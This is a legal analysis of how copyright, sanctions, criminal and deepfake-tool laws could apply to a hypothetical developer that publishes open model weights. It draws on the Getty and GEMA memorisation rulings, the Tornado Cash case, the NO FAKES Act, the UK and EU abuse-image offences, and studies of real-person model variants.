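The ruling protects developers less than it may seem to. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty never argued that the model stored its photographs, so Smith did not have to decide how the law treats a model that has memorised a work. On her reading of the act, a publisher with evidence of memorisation like that for Llama 3.1 70B and Harry Potter would have a much stronger claim than Getty had.

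The claim also depended on how people access a model. Someone in the UK who downloads the weights brings an article into the country, which raises the question of whether it is an infringing copy. Using the same model through a website would not raise that question, even if it produced identical pictures, because the weights stay on a foreign server and it is difficult to say that anyone has imported them.

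In December 2025, in a further ruling in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2025), Smith gave Getty permission to appeal. She called the point novel and important, and said that "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on it. She also formally dismissed the training claims, but had the order record that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest she had decided them. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The court does not appear to have given judgment by early December.

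If Getty wins, a model could be an infringing copy because of how its developer trained it, whether or not it memorised anything. Developers who train abroad could avoid this problem by keeping their weights on foreign servers and selling access over the web, but those who publish their weights could not. The law would discourage open release for a reason unrelated to how much it harms photographers.

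### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

A week after Smith's judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany. The case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Helene Fischer's "Atemlos". ChatGPT had produced the lyrics, largely word for word, in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and that users are responsible for what they ask the models to write.

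The court concluded that the lyrics were too long and distinctive for the match to be a coincidence, so the models must have memorised them. It treated this memorisation as reproduction under EU copyright law, which covers copying in any form, and thought it irrelevant that the models hold the words as probabilities. EU law lets people copy works to analyse them, but the court held that this exception does not extend to a lasting copy inside a model. It also held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the outputs, because the requests were so simple.

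The English and German rulings conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA had shown that the models could reproduce its members' song lyrics, while Getty had not tried to prove that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. Both courts asked whether the work was in the model, but they had different evidence about different models.

The Munich case concerned models that OpenAI runs on its own computers, not published weights. But the court's reasoning about memorisation would apply equally to Heron, and would make a filter much less useful as a defence. A filter that blocks song lyrics stops a hosted model from displaying them, but the lyrics are still in the weights. With an open-weight model, the user can also remove the filter and retrieve them.

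Larkfield would have to deal with the problem before release, because a later correction would leave the old version in use. Stability has retired all the versions of Stable Diffusion at issue in the Getty case, but anyone who downloaded the weights earlier can still run them. Larkfield could remove duplicate texts and pictures from the training data, since models tend to memorise repeated material, and then run a test like that of Cooper and colleagues on the works most likely to cause trouble.

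## Tornado Cash, sanctions and the prosecution of a software author

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot correct the copies people already have. The programmers behind Tornado Cash, a service that makes cryptocurrency payments hard to trace, gave up control of the core of their software in much the same way in 2020. North Korean hackers later used the service to launder stolen money. The US government sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, and prosecutors charged two of its three founders in 2023. Neither step involved copyright law, so the case gives some idea of how the government treats someone who writes a widely misused tool when the Betamax rule does not apply.

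### Pools that nobody can change

Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public record of payments kept by many independent computers. The record lists account addresses instead of names, but anyone who links an address to a person can see that person's other payments too. A mixer hides the payment trail by combining many people's money. *Tornado Cash and Blockchain Privacy* (Nadler and Schär, 2023) describes the simplest kind, in which users send their coins to a company and tell it privately where to send them.

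Tornado Cash operates without a company. Judge Don Willett describes how it works in *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024). A user who wants to hide the source of 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, sends it to a pool for deposits of that size and gets a secret key in return. Later the user enters the key, and the pool sends 100 ether to a new address. The pool is a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that runs automatically when someone sends it a request. An observer can easily match a deposit to its withdrawal if only one person has used the pool, but this is very difficult if thousands have. Every deposit, whoever makes it, therefore makes the other users harder to trace.

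The founders could originally change the pools' code, but in 2020 they permanently gave up this power in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Other parts of the system could still change.

| Part | What it does | Who could change it after 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Pools | Take deposits and pay whoever has the key | Nobody |
| Website | Gives users a simple way to reach the pools | The founders |
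| Relayers | Pay Ethereum's fee for a withdrawal and take a commission | The outsiders who run them |
| Relayer registry | Lists relayers and collects a fee from most of their transactions | Holders of a token called TORN, by vote |

Relayers pay the fee that Ethereum charges for each withdrawal. A user who instead sent money to the new address to cover the fee might reveal the connection that the pool hides. But users can do without relayers and the website, so people with enough skill could still have used the pools if the founders had shut down everything they controlled.

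### The 2022 sanctions and the illicit share

On 8 August 2022 the U.S. Treasury (2022) added Tornado Cash to its list of people and organisations that Americans may not do business with. Crowell & Moring's *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022) notes that the department had never before listed a software protocol that was not an organisation.

The Treasury announced that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer since 2019. That figure appears to include all deposits, lawful ones as well, because TRM Labs' *The TOP Takeover* puts total deposits by mid-2022 at more than $7 billion. The Treasury's more specific figures were much smaller. It attributed over $455 million to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking team, and roughly $104 million to two thefts in the summer of 2022.

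Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that $1.54 billion, or about 22% of the total, was illicit, according to OODA Loop. Chainalysis, another tracing firm, calculated that 10.5% of the funds were stolen, according to Blockworks' *Decentralized or Not, Officials Say Tornado Cash Responsible for Illicit Activity*. Chainalysis's figure may be lower because it covers only stolen funds. Both firms could count only the money they had linked to wrongdoing, so some of the rest may also have been illicit.

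Even so, the lawful share was probably far above the 10% that Justice Breyer thought sufficient in *Grokster*, and the mixer would easily pass the Betamax rule. The Treasury did not have to consider this. It acted under an executive order that covers anyone who has "materially assisted" certain cyberattacks from abroad, and the passage it relied on does not mention knowledge or intent. The Treasury also complained that Tornado Cash had repeatedly failed to impose effective controls. That is close to saying a safer design was available, but it did not specify which controls would have worked or what they would have cost.

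### Lawful users under a sanctions listing

Six users of the mixer sued the Treasury. Tyler Almeida had used it to donate to the Ukrainian war effort so that Russian hackers couldn't trace the gift to him. Kevin Vitale had started using it after someone linked his cryptocurrency dealings to his physical address. The listing banned their use of the mixer along with North Korea's, and people with money still in a pool had to ask the government for a licence to withdraw it.

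A sanctions listing makes use unlawful, whatever the user's purpose, while secondary liability falls on the supplier. If a court had ordered the founders to compensate a robbed exchange, Almeida could have gone on using the pools. Lawful users can still lose a product if damages drive its supplier out of business, but someone must first prove a particular wrong and the supplier's part in it.

The listing reduced use of the mixer, although the pools kept running. According to TRM figures reported by DL News, almost $3 billion passed through in the six months before the sanctions and less than $500 million in the same six months of 2023, a fall of almost 85%. Illicit money fell by about 80%. If a fifth of the money was illicit before the listing, those percentages imply that more than a quarter was illicit afterwards. North Korea's hackers largely moved to other mixers.

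The share of dirty money seems to have kept rising. Batycka's *Over half a billion in crypto loot laundered via Tornado Cash* reports an estimate by another tracing firm, Global Ledger, that more than 60% of deposits in 2024 came from high-risk sources. The firm classed $552 million as stolen, about a third of the $1.64 billion deposited, so the share depends heavily on how dirty money is defined. The tracing firms also use different methods, so the real change may be smaller than it looks. But the pools' code did not change. Under a usage-mix test, its developers might have escaped liability in 2022 and faced it in 2024, partly because the government had frightened away the lawful users.

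### Why the court held that the pools are not property

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in *Van Loon* that Tornado Cash's unchangeable pools are not property, so the Treasury could not block them.

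Willett began with the ordinary meaning of "property," which is something a person can own and normally keep other people from using. Nobody can keep anyone from using the pools, not even their authors. He pointed out that the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money despite the sanctions.

The Treasury replied that its own regulations define property to include contracts and services of any kind. Willett answered that a contract needs two parties, and a person who uses a pool deals only with software. He rejected the trial judge's comparison of the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. A vending machine has an owner who can restock it or unplug it, and the founders had given up any such power over the pools in 2020. He also rejected the claim that the pools are services, because a service involves human effort. He called them tools that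 people use in providing a service.

He acknowledged that this left a dangerous technology outside the sanctions law, and wrote that Congress would have to fill the gap. Levin, McDonald and colleagues note in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* that the ruling does not expressly extend to smart contracts that somebody can still change, and that the court did not decide whether Tornado Cash is an "entity" that the Treasury can list. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025.

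Heron's weights are not much like the pools in *Van Loon*, so the decision may not help Larkfield, even though it too has lost control of something it published. Everyone shares one set of pools, which nobody can switch off, whereas each copy of Heron sits on somebody's computer, and that person can delete it or refuse to let others use it. A copy is therefore easy to own. Larkfield may also keep some rights through the model's licence.

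These differences would matter most if Larkfield were a Chinese company, as the developers of most capable open-weight models are. *Van Loon* would not stop the Treasury from listing the company itself. An American hospital that had downloaded Heron a year earlier would then have to ask whether running it meant dealing in property in which Larkfield had an interest. The Treasury could argue that it did if the licence reserved rights to Larkfield, but the hospital would have a much stronger case if Larkfield had given up every right. The hospital could also rely on the act's exemption for "informational materials", though it is unclear whether that covers weights.

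Sanctioning a misused model would be a poor way to deal with it. Hospitals and banks would obey the ban because they have regulators and auditors. Carl, who used a modified copy of Heron to lock a hospital's files, would ignore it, and no public record like the blockchain would show that he was still running the model. The ban could therefore end many of the lawful uses while leaving most of the unlawful ones. Sanctions make more sense against named people, such as a criminal group or someone who prepares models for it, because other users of the same weights can keep using them.

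### The charges against Roman Storm

In August 2023 federal prosecutors in New York charged two of Tornado Cash's three founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov. Dutch police had arrested the third, Alexey Pertsev, a year earlier. Storm and Semenov each faced three conspiracy charges, for money laundering, running an unlicensed money-transmitting business and violating sanctions. Only Storm has stood trial in New York.

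One part of the money-transmitting statute punishes a business that fails to register with the government, and another punishes moving money that the defendant knows comes from crime or will fund it. Steptoe's *DOJ Trims Charges in Tornado Cash Case* (2025) explains that prosecutors dropped the first theory in May 2025 and kept the second. They therefore had to prove that the defendant knew of the money's link to crime, and a missing licence would not be enough.

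At a four-week trial that summer, prosecutors argued that Storm and his partners had built the mixer, paid for its infrastructure, promoted it and taken out more than $12 million in profits. According to the IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* (2025), more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds passed through the mixer. Hundreds of millions of dollars came from the Ronin hack, and the money kept moving after the FBI had publicly blamed the Lazarus Group. According to *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), an account by the cryptocurrency advocacy group DeFi Education Fund, the defence replied that Storm never held anyone's money, could not control the pools and had no agreement with any criminal.

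On 6 August 2025, the jury convicted Roman Storm on the money-transmitting charge but could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges, so prosecutors can try him again on both. The verdict form in *United States of America v. Roman Storm* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) is marked "guilty" for the money-transmitting charge and left blank for the other two. Blockworks' *Roman Storm seeks acquittal in Tornado Cash trial* wrongly reports that the jury acquitted him on the sanctions charge. The conviction carries up to five years in prison, and the two open charges up to 40.

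A deadlocked jury gives no reasons, so nobody can tell what divided the jurors. But Storm's one conviction is under a statute that expressly bases guilt on what people know about the money they move. No similar federal statute covers AI models, and Larkfield doesn't move anything for Carl after he downloads Heron.

### The argument over Cox

In September 2025 Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him on all three charges. He must show that no rational juror could convict him, even on the view of the evidence most favourable to the prosecution. His lawyers argue that failing to prevent a crime is different from agreeing to help with it. In April 2026 they cited *Cox*, in which the Supreme Court had just refused to hold an internet provider liable for knowingly serving copyright infringers.

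Prosecutors replied in a letter on 7 April that Storm's conduct "bears no resemblance" to Cox's (The Block, *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges*, 2026). They wrote that Cox had a "98% effective mechanism" against known infringement, whereas Storm's response to crime was "window dressing at best". They also accused him of lying to victims by telling them he had little control, when he and his partners had made over 250 changes to the mixer's infrastructure.

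The comparison with Cox's warnings is weaker than it sounds, because the Supreme Court did not base its ruling on them. The government can better distinguish *Cox* on the money-transmitting charge, because *Cox* interpreted a Copyright Act that does not mention contributory liability, while Congress wrote the money-transmitting statute to punish knowing conduct. The alleged lies are also more damaging than any missing safeguard, since a person with nothing to hide about his role has less reason to misdescribe it.

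*Cox* may help Storm more on the other two charges, where his lawyers can combine it with older criminal cases. Baydakova's *No Acquittal For Storm Today* describes a hearing on 9 April at which they cited a case about a merchant who sold sugar to an illegal distillery. He knew what the buyers were making, but he was not a conspirator because he had no stake in their business. A well-known case on the other side is *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug company that had sold a doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. The Court thought that selling a restricted drug in such quantities was stronger evidence of the seller's intentions than selling sugar.

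Heron is closer to sugar, because most people who want a general-purpose model want it for ordinary work. If someone trains a copy on methods of attacking hospitals and offers it on a criminal forum, that copy is closer to morphine. In either case, a court looks at what the seller supplied, to whom and in what circumstances, not at the share of all sugar or morphine that buyers misuse.

Failla could also acquit Storm on the ground that New York was the wrong place for the trial. Much of the hearing was about this question, since neither Storm nor his co-founders were based in New York. Other developers would learn very little from such an acquittal, because it would have nothing to do with software.

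She had still not ruled when she scheduled the retrial for 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026), and she appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. In the meantime, developers have only a statement of policy to reassure them. Foley & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers* reports that in August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that "developers of neutral tools, with no criminal intent" should not be responsible for others' misuse. Seven months later, the department's prosecutors asked to try Storm again. They evidently do not think he fits that description, and the statement includes no criteria for deciding which developers do.

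### Code as speech

Storm also argues that the First Amendment protects publishing software as speech, and that convicting him would punish him for it. Failla rejected a version of this argument before the trial, holding that "the functional capability of code is not speech" within the amendment's meaning. His lawyers raised it again in December 2025, at the end of a 59-page reply described in *After Tornado Cash Trial Roman Storm 59 page Motion for Acquittal* (Lee, 2026). At the April hearing, Failla indicated that she would not discuss it.

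Her ruling follows a familiar distinction between what code expresses and what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court that covers New York accepted that computer code is speech. It still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. The Treasury drew a similar line in 2022, when it said people could still interact with Tornado Cash's open-source code, but not use it to pool and transfer money.

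That line is harder to draw for weights. A programmer can read the mixer's source code, criticise it and teach from it without ever making a deposit. Heron's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way, and even a researcher who only wants to understand them usually has to run them. Larkfield could therefore argue that a ban on publishing the weights would suppress research. The government would reply that weights are far more functional than expressive, so a law against their harmful functions needs only the looser justification that *Corley* required. That reply seems stronger the more the law targets a specific danger. A law against publishing any capable model, or against models that express disfavoured opinions, would be much harder to defend.

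The First Amendment would protect Larkfield less if the case were about something other than publication. Staff who helped Carl attack a particular hospital could not defend themselves by arguing that their help was speech.

### How far the comparison with Heron goes

Larkfield has as little control over downloaded copies of Heron as Storm had over the pools. But the prosecution of Storm depended heavily on the other things he and his partners kept running, such as the website and the relayer registry. A laboratory that only uploads its weights runs nothing equivalent. If Larkfield also offers Heron on its own computers, it does run something equivalent, and it would be in a much worse position if Carl used that service.

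The mixer also differed from Heron because its lawful deposits helped to conceal the stolen ones. The prosecutor Ben Arad made this point at the hearing. It is harsh to describe Almeida's gift to Ukraine as help for North Korea, but Arad was right about how a pool works. When Anna draws a cartoon fox with her copy of Heron, she does not help to conceal anything Carl does. The argument that a service's ordinary business assists its criminal customers therefore does not apply to separate copies of a model.

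The government puts Storm's revenue at $12 million, while his lawyers say he earned nothing from Tornado Cash. The Fifth Circuit had found no evidence that the pools paid the organisation anything, although some relayers and token holders received fees. Prosecutors argue that a change to the relayer system in 2022 raised demand for TORN, which benefited the founders. Larkfield receives nothing when Carl runs Heron. If it makes money by selling other services to people who like the model, the connection between that income and any crime is much more remote. Profit alone would prove little anyway, since Chainalysis, which helped the government build its case, ran a relayer itself in 2022 to earn fees.

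Knowledge is probably the most important difference. The blockchain is public, so once the FBI had named the Lazarus Group, anyone could watch the stolen money enter the pools. A lawyer for one hacked exchange wrote to the founders while they were still running the service. Larkfield might read in a newspaper that a named gang uses Heron, but it would not see the gang's later requests and could not refuse them. Larkfield would be closer to Storm's position if it kept supplying updates to an account it knew belonged to the gang.

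Storm's partners had also added a tool that screened for sanctioned addresses. Prosecutors dismissed it as cosmetic, and an expert witness said the founders could have required users to register. Larkfield can expect the same criticism of a filter that anyone can delete. Such a filter still stops some casual misuse, so it is not a sham, but Larkfield would damage its case if it advertised the filter as real protection while its engineers joked about how easily users could remove it.

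When a developer can no longer change a product, that can also hurt its users. In December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation warned that the cryptography behind Tornado Cash is vulnerable to today's computers and urged people to withdraw their money (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). Nobody can repair the existing pools. Similarly, if Larkfield found that Heron wrote insecure code for hospitals, Larkfield could only warn them and publish a better version.

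Part of the government's case would make even that risky. Arad argued that Storm could have walked away when he learned that criminals were using the mixer, but had improved it instead, and that better anonymity "was very helpful to criminals". By the same reasoning, Larkfield would help Carl by releasing a Heron 2 that writes better code. Failla asked whether the government meant that Storm had designed the improvements to help criminals, or only that they had this unfortunate effect, and she doubted there was evidence of the former. The distinction is very important for open-weight models because nearly every improvement to a general-purpose model is useful to some criminal. If a developer could be convicted for making such an improvement, its safest course would be to abandon the model, including any work on its safeguards, as soon as it heard of the first misuse.

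## Laws against tools made for abuse images and digital replicas

Roman Storm's prosecutors had to use statutes about moving money because Congress had never written one about cryptocurrency mixers. A legislature can avoid this problem by banning a kind of tool directly and stating what makes it unlawful. Lawmakers have done this for software that breaks copy protection and software that makes sexual images of real people, and a US bill would do the same for software that imitates a particular person. These laws matter to people like Ben's former classmate because the Take It Down Act punishes people who publish intimate images, but not people who supply the software.

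Suppose Ben has also posted an adapter he made from the classmate's photographs, which lets anyone who loads it with Heron make pictures of her. Most of these laws would treat the adapter much more harshly than Heron, because liability under them depends on what a product is for.

### Three grounds in section 1201

In 1998 Congress banned trade in tools that get around the digital locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on DVDs. Section 1201(a)(2) of the copyright statute, reprinted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, gives three grounds for banning a tool, which roughly match the design, usage-mix and inducement tests.

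| Ground | Nearest test | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is "primarily designed or produced" to get around a lock | Design test, asking whether someone made the product for a wrong | The unlawful purpose must be the main one, but need not be the only one |
| It has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from that | Usage-mix test | A lawful purpose can count as well as actual lawful use |
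| The supplier, or someone working with the supplier, markets it for getting around a lock | Inducement test | Nobody has to prove that a customer infringed |

A tool is unlawful if it fails any one of the three tests. The Betamax rule is more lenient because it protects a product capable of substantial lawful use unless its supplier encourages infringement. In 2000 Judge Lewis Kaplan, the trial judge in the DVD case that became *Corley*, accepted that a tool could satisfy the Betamax rule and still violate section 1201.

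Supplying the tool is itself unlawful under the section, so liability is direct and the limits that *Cox* set on contributory liability don't apply.

Section 1201 doesn't cover Heron or Ben's adapter, because neither opens a digital lock. But a bill modeled on section 1201's wording would cover one of them.

### The NO FAKES Act and the "specifically identified individual"

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone a federal right over digital replicas, meaning highly realistic computer-generated versions of their voice or appearance. Donaldson (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* that the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the bill unanimously. The committee sent a revised text to the full Senate on 24 June 2026. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before January 2027.

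The bill repeats the three grounds of section 1201 almost word for word, but applies them to products that make unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals". That phrase distinguishes Ben's adapter from Heron. Ben designed the adapter to depict one woman without her permission, and it has little other use, whereas Larkfield did not design Heron to depict any particular person.

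If Ben instead published a complete set of altered weights, he could argue that the model still drafts letters. That argument might be enough under the Betamax rule, but under the bill it would help him only on the second ground, and the classmate could still argue that he altered the model primarily to depict her.

The bill includes a safe harbour for general tools. A supplier would not be "directly or secondarily liable" for users' replicas just because it made a product available, unless the product met one of the three grounds. This amounts to a Betamax rule for likenesses, but it is broader because the Betamax rule is no defence to vicarious liability. Larkfield could lose its protection by advertising Heron as a way to make pictures of a named actress, because the marketing ground applies to general products too.

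A supplier would be liable only if it also knew that the bill bans its product, or wilfully avoided knowing. A hosting site would generally become liable for user uploads only after a formal notice or court order, and it could keep its protection by removing the file. The law firm CMS puts the maximum penalty for an online service at $750,000 per product or service. Suppliers that are not online services could avoid liability by removing the material as soon as feasible after learning of the problem. Someone who publishes weights could realistically do this, since they would probably only have to take down the download page.

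The bill protects some uses of replicas, including news, satire and parody, unless the replica depicts sexually explicit conduct. A comedian who makes an adapter of a senator could therefore argue that this protection applies, but Ben could not.

The phrase "specifically identified" may leave a gap. A "nudify" app makes a nude image from whatever photograph a user uploads, so its maker can argue that the app wasn't designed to depict any particular person. If a court agreed, the safe harbour might protect the maker from claims over the images users create, although almost everyone would call the app a tool made for abuse.

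### Two UK offences with different mental elements

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, creates one offence for tools that make child sexual abuse images and another for tools that make intimate images of real people.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime in England and Wales to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, which is broad enough to cover model weights and adapters. The maximum sentence is five years. An August 2026 copy of the Act still marked the section as not yet in force.

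The words "for use for creating" direct a court to the purpose for which someone made the tool, though the section does not mention intent. People who possess or supply the tool have a defence if they can prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. This defence is not available to people who make or adapt it, presumably because they know what they made it for. Someone who received the tool without asking for it has a defence to a possession charge if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Other defences cover preventing or investigating crime, and certain work by the security services and the regulator Ofcom. A hosting site commits no offence if it did not know what a user had uploaded and removes it promptly on finding out.

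This offence does not cover Heron, even if a determined user could make it produce such images, because Larkfield did not make it for that use. It would cover Ben's adapter if the classmate were a child and he had adapted Heron to make sexual pictures of her. The ban on possession is particularly important for open weights because it gives people who have already copied a modified model a reason to delete it and lets the police act against those who keep it.

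Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, covers people who make, adapt, supply or offer a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The maximum sentence is three years, and possession alone is not an offence. The test of purpose is objective and depends on whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the thing was for that use. Prosecutors therefore do not have to prove what Ben was thinking, and he could not avoid liability by putting "for artistic use only" on the download page.

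The offence covers only intimate images, so it is narrower in that respect than the NO FAKES Act, which applies to any realistic likeness. If Ben's page showed the classmate in a raincoat and contained nothing suggestive, prosecutors would need other evidence of what the adapter was for, such as the forum where he had advertised it.

No reasonable person would think that Larkfield supplies Heron as a generator of intimate images, since Heron writes letters and code and refuses requests for such images. A modified Heron that draws nude pictures of imaginary adults is a harder case. Its maker may say that the model was never meant to depict real people, but a jury might disagree if users could easily add a real person's likeness.

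The maker would then need to prove the act's main defence, that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the tool being used without consent. This is similar to the second reading of the design test, which asks whether a safer design was feasible. Someone who publishes weights cannot block uploaded photographs of real people, as a hosted service could, so a court might have to decide whether releasing the model openly was compatible with taking all reasonable steps.

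### The EU ban and general-purpose models

The European Union's ban took effect on 2 December 2026 under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which added two prohibitions to the AI Act (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*). The first, which Jarovsky (2026) quotes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, forbids marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without explicit consent. A parallel prohibition covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

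The ban is narrower than that wording suggests when read alone, though still wider than the other laws. The wording alone might cover nearly every capable image generator, because almost any of them can produce such a picture for someone who gets past its safeguards. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the deal negotiators reached in May covered systems marketed for the purpose, systems marketed without reasonable safety measures, and the use of a system to make the images. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the final text is not limited to systems designed for the purpose.

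The requirement of reasonable safety measures could catch a general model, whatever its maker's purpose. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. Both suit hosted services, but neither would restrain someone who runs their own copy of Heron. Open release may be impossible if regulators expect those measures, but Larkfield can comply if they accept careful selection of training data and tests before release.

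There is also some doubt about whether Larkfield supplies a "system". The AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model plus the other components people need to use it. A firm that builds an app around Heron plainly supplies a system, but someone who uploads only weights, or only an adapter, can argue that they do not. That argument would be weaker for Larkfield because it also supplies a filter program. The act's general exemption for open-source systems does not extend to banned practices, so it would not help Larkfield.

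The European Commission may settle some of this in guidelines, and it is taking comments on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The Commission's original proposal did not include the ban. The Council and the Parliament added it during 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The digital-rights group EDRi complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban through by the wrong process. The uncertainty over open weights makes that complaint somewhat persuasive, even for people who support the ban's aim.

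### How many modified models depict real people

Models like Ben's adapter are common. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, collected the public records of every model variant that users had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, and people had downloaded them about 14.9 million times. Four-fifths were adapters. Some depicted little-known people, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

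The researchers also examined 15,349 variants of two popular open-weight model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged from the names and descriptions that 2,083 were for depicting identifiable people, which was 7.3% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants. Of the 2,083, 96% depicted women.

These figures describe what people posted and downloaded, not what they made. Hawkins and his colleagues generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, and could not see what happened on users' computers. They also missed models that people share privately, and may have double-counted some models that appeared on both sites.

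The Flux figures show why a usage-mix test is hard to apply. On Civitai, 35% of the Flux variants in the study depicted real people, but those variants accounted for only 21% of downloads. Neither figure includes people who use Flux without a variant. A court could not tell from either figure how much of Flux's use was abusive.

Some people who want a model of a real person don't ask for sexual images. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) studied 4,847 requests on Civitai in which users offered payment for a model or picture. They found 323 requests for real people, 289 of them women, and classed only 24 of the 323 as sexually explicit. Some of the other buyers may have wanted sexual images without saying so. Hawkins and colleagues found that creators often hinted at sexual use without stating it, because the site banned explicit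 sample images of real people. These hints are a good reason for the UK's objective test, which lets a court consider them as well as the label.

The NO FAKES Act would not depend on such hints, since many of these models are named after the person they depict. Enforcement could also start with a few prolific creators. One Civitai user had posted 975 of the "Celebrity" models, although about half of the 2,804 creators had posted only one.

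Ghosh and colleagues note that Civitai tightened its rules on real people across the whole site in May 2025. In September 2026, Wang, Xu and Lin reported in *Monet* that they had searched eight sites for image models that their creators advertised for uses the sites prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, of which 935 depicted real people. Comparing that 935 with the earlier count of more than 34,000 doesn't show whether the new rules worked, because Wang and colleagues searched with a short list of keywords, while the Oxford researchers collected everything under one tag.

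About 12% of the models that Wang and colleagues found were still available through an archive after the original site had banned them. The UK law addresses this by exempting hosts only if they promptly remove such material once they know they hold it, but a host beyond the reach of British courts may ignore the law.

### The base model's part in the harm

Critics can object that laws aimed at Ben's adapter punish the last person in the chain and leave out the company that made the abuse possible. An adapter does nothing without a base model, and in the data that Wang and colleagues collected, about four-fifths of the models whose creators named a base were built on one of three families. The Oxford study found that "Celebrity" uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out.

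Base models can also produce harmful pictures without modification. Wang and colleagues gave 18 base models and 170 modified ones a set of harmful prompts, and had another AI model score the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The base models averaged 3.07. The modified models averaged 3.12 on the full set of prompts and 3.42 on prompts that matched their advertised purpose, so much of the apparent difference may come from the choice of prompts.

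The best reply is that the adapter contributes what hurts the classmate most. Heron was not trained on pictures of her and cannot draw her until Ben supplies her likeness. Larkfield did not target her and has no way of knowing she exists. A criminal law that treated Larkfield like Ben would not distinguish making something people can misuse from making something for misuse. It would also threaten every illustrator and small firm that uses Heron lawfully.

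It is also often unclear who counts as the base model's developer. Two of the three leading families are modified versions of an earlier Stable Diffusion model, and they account for more than half of the models with a named base. If the law held "the base developer" liable, a court would have to choose between the company that trained the original and whoever modified it next.

This reply justifies keeping Larkfield out of offences that depend on purpose, but it does not show that Larkfield should owe no duty. Ben's adapter supplies the classmate's face, while much of Heron's ability to draw a sexual image may come from its original training. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that base developers could remove more sexually explicit material before training, though they warn that the benefit is limited because users can easily fine-tune the model afterwards. That benefit may still justify an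 inexpensive precaution, especially if it stops people less determined than Ben. The EU's requirement of reasonable safety measures can take account of this benefit, whereas the NO FAKES safe harbour would protect Larkfield whether or not it took the precaution.

A duty of this kind is fair only if developers can lawfully find out what their models do. Testing whether a model produces child sexual abuse images has been legally risky in Britain because creating or possessing such an image is a crime. While the Crime and Policing Bill was before Parliament, the government proposed giving itself the power to authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run such tests, according to Today's Family Lawyer's *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source*. Larkfield would need the results before it published Heron's weights.

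## Downloaded language models and what their developers can know and prevent

Larkfield will learn so little after releasing Heron that it has to test the model beforehand. A court would need an estimate of how people use the model to apply a usage-mix test. It would need evidence that a safer design was feasible and would have reduced the harm to apply a design test. Nobody has good evidence of how people use language models they run themselves. Researchers can compare designs before release, but so far they have found a safer one for only some kinds of harm.

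### What leaves a record

Once Heron's weights are public, Larkfield could look for four kinds of evidence about their use.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Download counts | How often people fetched the files | Whether anyone ran them, how many people share one copy, and what they asked |
| Traffic through hosting services | How much people use a model, and roughly for which subjects | Everyone who runs the model on their own machine |
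| Published modified versions | What modifiers offer to the public | How often people use those versions, and any that circulate privately |
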